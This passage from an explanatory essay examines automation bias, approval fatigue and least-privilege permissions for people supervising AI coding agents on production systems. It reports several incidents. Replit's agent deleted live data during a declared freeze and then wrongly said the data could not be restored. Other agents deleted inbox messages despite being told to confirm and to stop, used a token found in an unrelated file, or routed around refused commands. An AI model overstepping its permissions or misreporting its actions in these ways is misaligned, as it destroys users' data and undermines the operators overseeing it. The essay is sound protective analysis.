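Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other, so someone who saw only those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. Similarly, a firm whose AI tool has given good advice all year can't tell from that year's results how well its operators would resist bad advice.

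The drop is probably larger than the harm done by the bad advice itself, because it is measured against radiologists' performance with good advice rather than their performance alone. The researchers also made up the AI system, and few hospitals would tolerate an error rate of 12 in 40 for long.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that were not there. For the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected readers better here than it did with mammograms, but 30 readings per group are too few to put much weight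 on the difference.

When AI misses something, people's errors look more like lapses of attention. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. The radiologists looked at those images less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model and suggests that many of these cancers went unseen because the radiologists didn't search hard enough.

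A language model also differs from these systems in giving reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust advice too much, but found no study that tested this directly. Reasons could also reduce misplaced trust, since a bad reason can reveal an error. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Those given recommendations containing errors made less accurate diagnoses than those given recommendations without errors, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them.

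### From cockpits and clinics to servers

None of these experiments involved a server, and server operators have some advantages over the participants. Faults in the simulators disappeared after ten seconds, but an approval prompt will usually wait while the operator reads the documentation or phones someone. Operators can also check some facts definitively, such as whether a file changed this morning, whereas two radiologists may disagree about a shadow on a mammogram. Complacency largely vanished when participants had only one task, so operators could avoid much of it by closing their email before approving a deletion.

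Other differences suggest the opposite. In the simulators, the aids failed between 12% and 44% of the time, often enough for participants to see them fail. A good agent in late 2026 may go months without a serious mistake on a small system. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also occur with programs that were 99% reliable or better, but they did not test any. Most importantly, the students in Skitka's experiments could read a gauge, while the shop's operator cannot understand much of what is on the screen.

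Novices who administer production systems probably make the same kind of error, though probably not at the same rate. These findings are good evidence that competent people will accept much of a tool's wrong advice even when they have been warned that it can fail and can see the correct information. Using the 41% from a student flight simulator in a risk assessment for a database would be a mistake. Records of what developers do at real approval prompts are a better source.

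### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows how much depends on checking:

missed errors = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught

In the earlier example, an imaginary operator runs 1,000 AI-written commands a year. The table adds the share of errors they fail to catch, and its numbers are invented.

| Situation | Actions | Error rate | Errors made | Share not caught | Missed errors |
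|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, careful checking | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Better tool, equally careful checking | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Better tool, careless checking | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Better tool, careless checking, more use | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 80% | 20 |

The better tool makes a quarter as many errors per action. If the operator misses four times the share of them, as many errors go unnoticed as before, and any further decline in checking would leave the operator worse off. If the operator also trusts the tool with five times as many actions, five times as many errors go unnoticed.

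Complacency can raise an operator's miss rate to 100% at most, so an operator who used to miss 20% of errors can get at most five times worse. If a new tool makes less than a fifth as many errors as the old one over the same number of actions, fewer errors will go unnoticed even if the operator stops checking altogether. A smaller improvement may not make up for the complacency.

The result is different for a novice, who gets most of the benefit of a better tool even without checking its work, because they caught few errors to begin with. Suppose the shop's operator misses 90% of errors from the start because they cannot recognise them. With the original tool, 18 errors a year get through. With the better tool and no checking at all, 5 do. Urging the novice to concentrate also achieves little. Even if it doubled the share of errors they caught, from 10% to 20%, they would still miss 16 a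 year with the original tool.

The formula doesn't account for how errors change as a tool improves. The errors that remain are probably the more convincing ones, so operators may miss a larger share of them even if they stay just as attentive. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although twenty badly named log files do far less harm than one deleted database.

### When relying on the tool is reasonable

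Many people would argue that it is rational to rely on a tool that is nearly always right, because checking takes time and an operator who investigates every command might as well not have the tool. Bainbridge herself mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Most commands aren't worth checking. A check is worthwhile if the time it takes is less than the error rate multiplied by the chance that the check catches an error and by the loss it would prevent, measured in time. Suppose a check takes two minutes, one command in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator would catch half of the wrong ones. The check is then worthwhile only if an error would cause a loss equivalent to more than 4,000 minutes of work, or about 67 hours. Deleting the only copy of the orders database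 could easily do that much damage, but listing files couldn't.

For a novice who would catch only one wrong command in 20, the loss would have to exceed 667 hours, about four months of full-time work, to justify stopping to check. Some losses are that large, so a novice should still stop before deleting a database. But they are so unlikely to catch the error that they would do better to spend the time making sure the database is backed up somewhere else.

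Skitka's results allow a similar calculation. Students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on the events where it failed. If all mistakes were equally serious, they were right to rely on it. The aid would do more harm than good if the mistakes it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary ones. On a production system the difference can be much larger than that, because most mistakes only produce an error message but a few destroy data.

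An operator who skips a check for good reasons will sometimes miss an error, so a missed error does not prove complacency. Reliance becomes complacency when the operator stops adjusting how carefully they check to what is at stake, for example by giving an `rm` on the database server the same half-second glance as a `df -h`. It is also complacent to trust a tool on one kind of task because of its record on another, since three hundred successful read-only commands are almost no evidence that the first command to delete something will be correct.

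Even a relevant record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 300 deletions with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical "rule of three". That estimate also assumes the operator would have noticed any error, so if they stopped checking after the first 50 deletions, only those 50 count as evidence.

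## What people do when an agent asks for approval

An approval prompt in a coding agent is usually a few lines of text showing the command the agent wants to run, sometimes a sentence about why, and a short list of answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while they work.

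### How much a yes covers

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent asks to delete one log file from last year. The operator can approve only that deletion or give an approval that also covers later actions. Salerno and colleagues note that two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, separate one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer.

| Kind of approval | What it covers | When the agent asks again |
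|---|---|---|
| Single | This deletion | At the next command that needs approval |
| For the session | Matching commands until the session ends | In the next session |
| Standing rule | Every command that fits the rule, in later sessions too | After somebody removes the rule |
| Everything | Nearly all commands | Hardly ever |

Claude Code has three kinds of standing rule. An *allow* rule runs a matching command without asking, an *ask* rule asks the user for approval, and a *deny* rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, deny rules hold in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Anthropic's documentation also explains that Claude Code enforces these rules, while an instruction typed to the model affects only what the model tries to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions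 a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

A standing rule can allow far more than its author has in mind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files too. A rule that allows `ssh`, the program for logging in to a remote server, would have the same flaw, because the rest of the line can contain any command for that server.

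Mode names can also mislead a novice. In Claude Code's accept-edits mode, the agent can delete files in its working directory with `rm`, as well as edit them, without asking. If the shop's operator had started the agent inside PostgreSQL's data directory, the agent could probably have emptied `pg_wal` without asking for approval.

Some approval prompts include an option that stops most later prompts. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, one option can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and lets a second model decide on later ones. Wang and colleagues warn that each "always allow" expands an agent's permissions, and that products have no systematic way to reduce them again.

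Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, a barrier that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, the sandbox lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks its commands from using the network. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. This spares a programmer many prompts about harmless edits, but it helps less with a remote server, because every command to that server needs the network. Users can also tell Codex never to ask, with or without the sandbox.

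### An experiment with people outside software

Yan tested how well different permission designs protect people without a technical background. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were *overreach*, actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. Each request described the action in plain words.

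Participants used one of three designs:

- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four people had help from a language model, which had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Thirty-five people wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

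The people who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the model's help and 59.6% for those who approved every action. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap between writing rules and approving every action at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means each person who wrote rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions. The adjusted gap between writing rules and using the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

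The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts per person to about 11, but they saved little time. Participants who used them spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the rules did so little

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which blocks nothing and leaves the decision for later. The other 26 rules decided in advance, 10 by allowing a category ("allow") and 16 by forbidding it ("never"). Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, 199 led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped the remaining 31.

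Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Forbidding all spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known what requests were coming.

The "ask" rules explain why writing rules gave so little protection, but not why it gave *less* than approving every action. Both groups saw the same prompts for most of the overreach. If the people who wrote rules had approved their 199 requests at the other group's rate of 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the other group did. Instead they approved 66.8%, and they had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

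| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with the model's help | Approved by people who wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
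| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The right-hand column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter, including cautious people who chose "never". That raises the percentages somewhat, but it can't explain the 20-point gap in blocking, which is measured across everyone. The smaller number of prompts can't explain it either, since people with the model's help saw only ten and approved 46% of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is only a guess, since Yan did not collect people's reasons.

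Some of these approvals were probably good decisions, because overreach here means that nobody had requested the action, and many travellers would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight. But Yan had asked participants beforehand what they would want. Among the people who wrote rules, 56 of the later prompts were for actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the details, but a "never" rule would have enforced their earlier answer.

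Participants felt in control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably. A novice's feeling of control over an agent is therefore not evidence of protection.

The experiment had some weaknesses. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, Yan recruited 19 later and only for that group, so they were not randomly assigned. The result was similar without them, with a gap of 25 points. Participants also risked none of their own money or data, and the session took only about 11 minutes. An operator with a live database has more reason to be careful, but is also likely to understand the requests less well, since deleting a write-ahead log takes more explaining than deleting an old timesheet.

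### Developers who know what the commands do

Developers understand commands much better than Yan's participants, but many don't look closely either. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lower for each individual type, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

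Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were only slightly more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate real difference.

Approving an agent's commands is quite different from reviewing code. A reviewer can reread code the next day, but someone approving a command has to predict what it will do, often while busy with other work. A firm deciding who may approve commands on its production system should therefore not rely much on someone's reputation as a code reviewer.

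Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to carelessly approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That is plausible, but careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions. The study tested 76 combinations of reviewing habits and action types, and only six were significant. One of the six went in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation *more* likely to let agents read sensitive files without a close look.

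Developers who knew of problems with agents were less careful about approving actions. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

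It seems unlikely that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Some of these developers may watch the agent as it works and rely less on the prompts, or they may have learned about the risks from their own close calls. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that sending a novice a list of AI disasters is a poor substitute for other safeguards. A lesson like Skitka's, on specific mistakes, may help more.

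These figures are self-reported. People who click through prompts without reading may not remember doing it, or may not want to admit it, so the true figures could be higher. The question also did not distinguish between approving a harmless command such as `df -h` at a glance and approving a deletion that way. Wu and colleagues did not ask about allow rules, so a developer whose settings approve almost everything could truthfully report few careless approvals because they see few prompts. The researchers also discarded 380 of the 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or suspicious, a strict filter that may have removed some honest answers.

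### How practitioners decide

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter focused on the command or the title.

Most of them checked some requests more carefully than others. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request surprised them. More than half said they would never grant an agent root access, which is full control of a machine. Checking selectively is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on recognising which requests are risky or surprising. Much of what an agent does on a database server surprises a novice, and much of the rest looks routine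 because the novice doesn't know what it does.

A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and then "stopped caring". Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Someone else, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, reported reading nothing at all.

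Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. Suppose the shop's operator has approved 200 file deletions. A product could take this as a sign of trust and offer to approve future deletions automatically. If the operator checked the deletions and found them sound, that may be what they want. But if they stopped reading after the first dozen and approved the rest out of habit, the new rule would give the agent a permission they never deliberately granted.

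A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable approach or had got around the refusals. Refusing one command does not forbid the agent from pursuing the same goal with another. If the shop's operator refused `rm`, the agent might propose `find` with `-delete`, which removes the same files but looks like a search.

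### How much of this is fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention as approval prompts pile up. Anthropic's records seem to show it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the company's August 2026 article gives a figure of 97%. The later article also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

An approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review requests. If only one command in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

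In a more informative test, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. In each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

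Fatigue could explain that fall, but it can't easily explain why 83% approved the dangerous command early on. In Yan's experiment, too, people approved two in five unrequested actions during a day with only 18 prompts. Shorter sessions and fewer prompts might help, but they wouldn't solve most of the problem.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own project, which probably made them less careful. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate fatigue, because people who click quickly are more likely to get through 50 prompts. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with its own model-based reviewer, so it had an interest in a low human score. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that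 asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

People may pay less attention to repeated approval requests because of *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps appearing. Wu and colleagues support this explanation by citing *How polymorphic warnings reduce habituation in the brain* (2015), in which Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used a brain scanner to study responses to computer security warnings. People paid less attention to the warnings as they saw them again, but the effect was weaker when the warnings changed their appearance.

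The scanner study measured brain responses to security warnings, so it cannot show how often people approve harmful commands. Security warnings also tend to have much the same content each time, whereas approval prompts show different commands in the same frame, and any danger lies in the command. Changing the frame's colour might get someone to look again, but it would not explain what the command does.

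### Skill or complacency

As people use an agent more, many turn the approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

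Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each step before it runs, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, users become better supervisors with experience, saving their attention for when it is needed.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. A person who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing. Once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if the person were no more watchful. The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures more sceptically, concluding that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. About 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption.

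Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a third of developers cited a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, while more cited misunderstood tasks or unwanted changes.

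Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and beginners may approve each action mainly because the product was set up that way. People who dislike working with an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the users who get that far may have been more trusting from the start.

The pattern probably reflects both skill and complacency, but we can't tell how much of each, because nobody recorded which mistakes the users missed. A much better test would be to plant the same dangerous commands in the sessions of new and experienced users. If the experienced users caught more of them while approving less, that would suggest skill.

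Either way, a novice operator has little reason to copy the experienced users. After 750 sessions, the shop's operator would know a lot about the agent but might still know nothing about PostgreSQL. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. It adds that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Both points are further reasons for a novice working on a live database not to copy experienced users.

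### What a prompt can do for a novice

An approval prompt works best for a novice when an action plainly doesn't fit the request. If the shop's operator asks for a list of the largest directories and the agent requests approval to delete one, the operator can refuse without knowing anything about databases. Yan's participants had no background in software, but those who decided on every action still refused about 60% of the overreach. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 67% were also less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task.

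The clue doesn't help when the harmful action matches the task. At the shop, for example, the operator asked for files to delete, and the tool suggested some.

The prompt still gives the operator time to get help or copy the data elsewhere. People seldom do either unless they have doubts, so it is better to decide in advance which requests always require help. A novice can follow a rule such as "I will not approve a deletion on the database server without help" even if they can't judge whether the deletion is safe.

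Anthropic reports that few testers caught a dangerous command, yet in the same article it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice makes sense for someone who takes their time and can work out what a change will do, but at the shop the reviewer would be the same person who approved the `rm`.

An operator can make some of these decisions before anything breaks by writing a deny rule. In Claude Code, the rule would still apply even if the operator later turned off the prompts in frustration. But the operator can remove the rule, and a rule that blocks `rm` by name may not stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

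## Least-privilege access for the operator and the agent

A permission on the server is harder to bypass than a deny rule that blocks `rm` by name. If the agent's account has no right to delete the files in `pg_wal`, then `rm`, `find` with `-delete` and a Python script all fail, because they all delete files through the operating system, which enforces the permission.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program holds only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit they gave was limiting the damage from an accident or error, though the rule also helps against intruders.

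They also recommended that a system refuse everything that no rule allows, because people make mistakes when they write rules. If someone forgets to allow an action the operator needs, the operator soon runs into the refusal and complains, whereas nobody may notice a missing ban on a dangerous action until that action happens.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The current wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, permits only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. The assigned task must therefore be specific enough to write permissions for, such as "read the logs and restart the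 database" rather than "look after the website".

NIST has not finished its guidance for AI agents. In a draft released in February 2026, it asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed guidance for a single agent as a proposed use case.

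### Ways to narrow access

Finding a fault mostly means reading, so an agent can do a lot of useful work with read-only access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes read-only access the default in a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. It also withholds some permissions that look modest, such as reading stored passwords or opening a command line inside a running program, because an agent could use either to gain more permissions.

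Read-only access requires some setup. PostgreSQL closes its data directory to other accounts, so an ordinary account on the shop's server can't measure the size of `pg_wal`. Somebody has to grant permission for that specific measurement, or the operator will be tempted to give the agent full rights to find out what is filling the disk.

The agent should also have its own identity. If it borrows the operator's credential, it can do everything the operator can, and the server's records won't show which of them did what. NIST warns about this loss of accountability with any shared account. Podala Narasimha goes further and has the system check both identities when an agent works for a person:

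allowed actions = actions the agent may take ∩ actions the person may take

An agent helping a user can be limited to actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. Suppose a company's agent may restart any server, and a novice who may restart only the website asks it for help. Under this limit, the agent can restart only the website. Without it, the novice could use the agent to do things their own account forbids.

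Staging and production need different credentials as well as different addresses. If the shop uses one password for both databases, an agent with the wrong address connects to production and continues its task there. Production rejects the login if the passwords differ and the agent has only the one for staging.

Some tasks need wider permissions for a short time, and those permissions should expire on their own. Under NIST's catalogue, systems automatically remove or disable temporary accounts after a set period, so removal doesn't depend on an administrator remembering to do it. If the shop's operator needs wider access for one hour a month, a temporary permission is open to misuse for 12 hours a year instead of 8,760. This greatly reduces the chance that an agent will misuse the permission when it isn't needed. It doesn't prevent mistakes during the hour itself, when the operator is probably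 in a hurry and may be deleting things.

These restrictions fail if the agent can find a credential with broader permissions. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an agent at a company called PocketOS deleted a live database after finding an access token in an unrelated file. The shop has a similar hazard because its website logs in to the database with a password in a configuration file. An agent that edits the website can read the password and log in too.

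In Podala Narasimha's design, a separate program holds the passwords, makes requests for the agent and returns only the results. A small shop can get much of the benefit by letting the agent work on a copy of the website whose configuration file contains only the staging password. The shop can also give the website a database login that can add and change orders but doesn't own the tables, because PostgreSQL lets only owners and administrators delete a whole table.

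### A policy for the bicycle shop

Suppose the shop pays a freelance database administrator to set up accounts on the database server. The policy might read:

1. The operator may read the server's logs and see how full its disks are.
2. The operator may restart the database, and no other program.
3. The agent has its own account. It may do the reading in rule 1 but may not restart anything.
4. Only the freelancer's account may delete a database or its files, or change these rules.
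5. The server refuses everything else.

On the Saturday when the disk fills up, the operator tries three commands.

`journalctl -u postgresql` displays the database's log. The operator can read it because their account belongs to the group that may read logs, and it shows that the disk is full. The agent could also have run the command.

`sudo systemctl restart postgresql` restarts the database. `sudo` runs a single command with an administrator's rights if the server's list of permissions allows that account to run it. The freelancer listed this exact command for the operator, so the server runs it. The database will probably stop again because the disk is still full, but the attempt does no harm. The server would refuse the same command from the agent, whose account has no commands on the list.

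Then the AI tool describes `pg_wal` as old database logs, and the operator runs `sudo rm` on its contents. The server rejects the command because `rm` isn't on the list of allowed `sudo` commands. The operator tries again without `sudo`, and Linux blocks the deletion because the files belong to the database's own account. The operator may still believe the files are rubbish, but the orders in the database are safe. If the database were running, a separate check inside PostgreSQL would block `dropdb`, which deletes a whole database.

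Rule 3 is less protective than it looks, because an operator who trusts the agent can type any restart it suggests. The rule mainly prevents the agent from restarting the database twenty times overnight while nobody is there.

The shop is still closed, because the policy that prevented a disaster also stops the operator from safely freeing space by deleting last year's system logs. The freelancer could have foreseen this and added permission to run one prepared script that deletes compressed system logs more than six months old. That would free 2 gigabytes, probably enough to start the database and take orders until the freelancer can remove the leftover setting. Permission to run that script is much safer than permission to run `rm`, because the script's author has already chosen which files it can delete.

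### A freeze that nobody could enforce

The shop could instead have told the agent never to delete database files. An instruction like this can seem to work as well as a permission until the agent fails to follow it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. Fortune reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both development and live data.

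Lemkin declared the freeze only in the conversation, so the agent's access to the database did not change. A twelfth warning would not have changed it either. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to remove the agent's permission to change the database until Lemkin restored it.

When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had panicked at empty query results and broken an instruction to get approval first. Its account is poor evidence of the cause, because it also told him that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it.

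Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company announced separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the change as in beta that month. Replit also announced better tools for undoing changes and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze.

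Replit's current guide, *Development and production*, explains that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Users can edit production data themselves, but must turn editing on first. These restrictions protect novices who have never heard of least privilege and have configured nothing.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies that change to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. But a novice has to understand what they are approving. If the agent renames the column "phone" to "mobile" and the user doesn't confirm when publishing that it is a rename, Replit deletes the phone numbers.

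Replit's previous database system had another gap. When a user copied an app, the copy kept the original's database connection, so two apps that looked separate could change the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

### A production database in place of a test one

A month later, a developer who had given an agent direct access to production lost a database in a different way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) summarises the developer's own Reddit post about the loss. The developer, a self-described "vibe coder" (someone who builds software mainly by telling an AI what to make), had a personal website that stored its data on Supabase, a database hosting service. The agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

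*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes how an AI agent caused a production database to be wiped. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can replay the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of changes. Nearly 130 entries about software tools were lost, along with users and reviews, and two tables missing from the outdated set disappeared. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

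In this case, only a label separated the test database from production. Prisma treated the database at whatever address it received as disposable. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that the tool empties a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Many hosting services require users to enter the shadow database's address by hand, so one connection string in the wrong field can erase a real database.

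Separate credentials would have prevented the loss, because an agent with only a test database's password could not have logged in to production, even with the right address. A read-only production credential would also have prevented it, because Prisma could have connected but not deleted anything. A clearer name for the production database might have helped, but the agent could still have put it in the wrong field.

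But the developer wanted the agent to repair the live database, and an agent without access to production cannot do that alone. The usual solution is for the agent to write and test the change on a copy, and for a person or a separate program with its own credential to apply it to production. Madden reports that Prisma plans a service that would apply such changes remotely, so neither the user nor the agent would need permission to modify the production database.

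Madden calls accidents like this "tool failures" and argues for removing dangerous commands from the tools. The criticism is fair, even though Prisma has a new version to promote, because a command with "diff" in its name shouldn't empty a database without asking for confirmation. But safer tools are no substitute for permissions because, as Madden acknowledges, no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

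### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

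Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. It told The Stack that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected". A *role* is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

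The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

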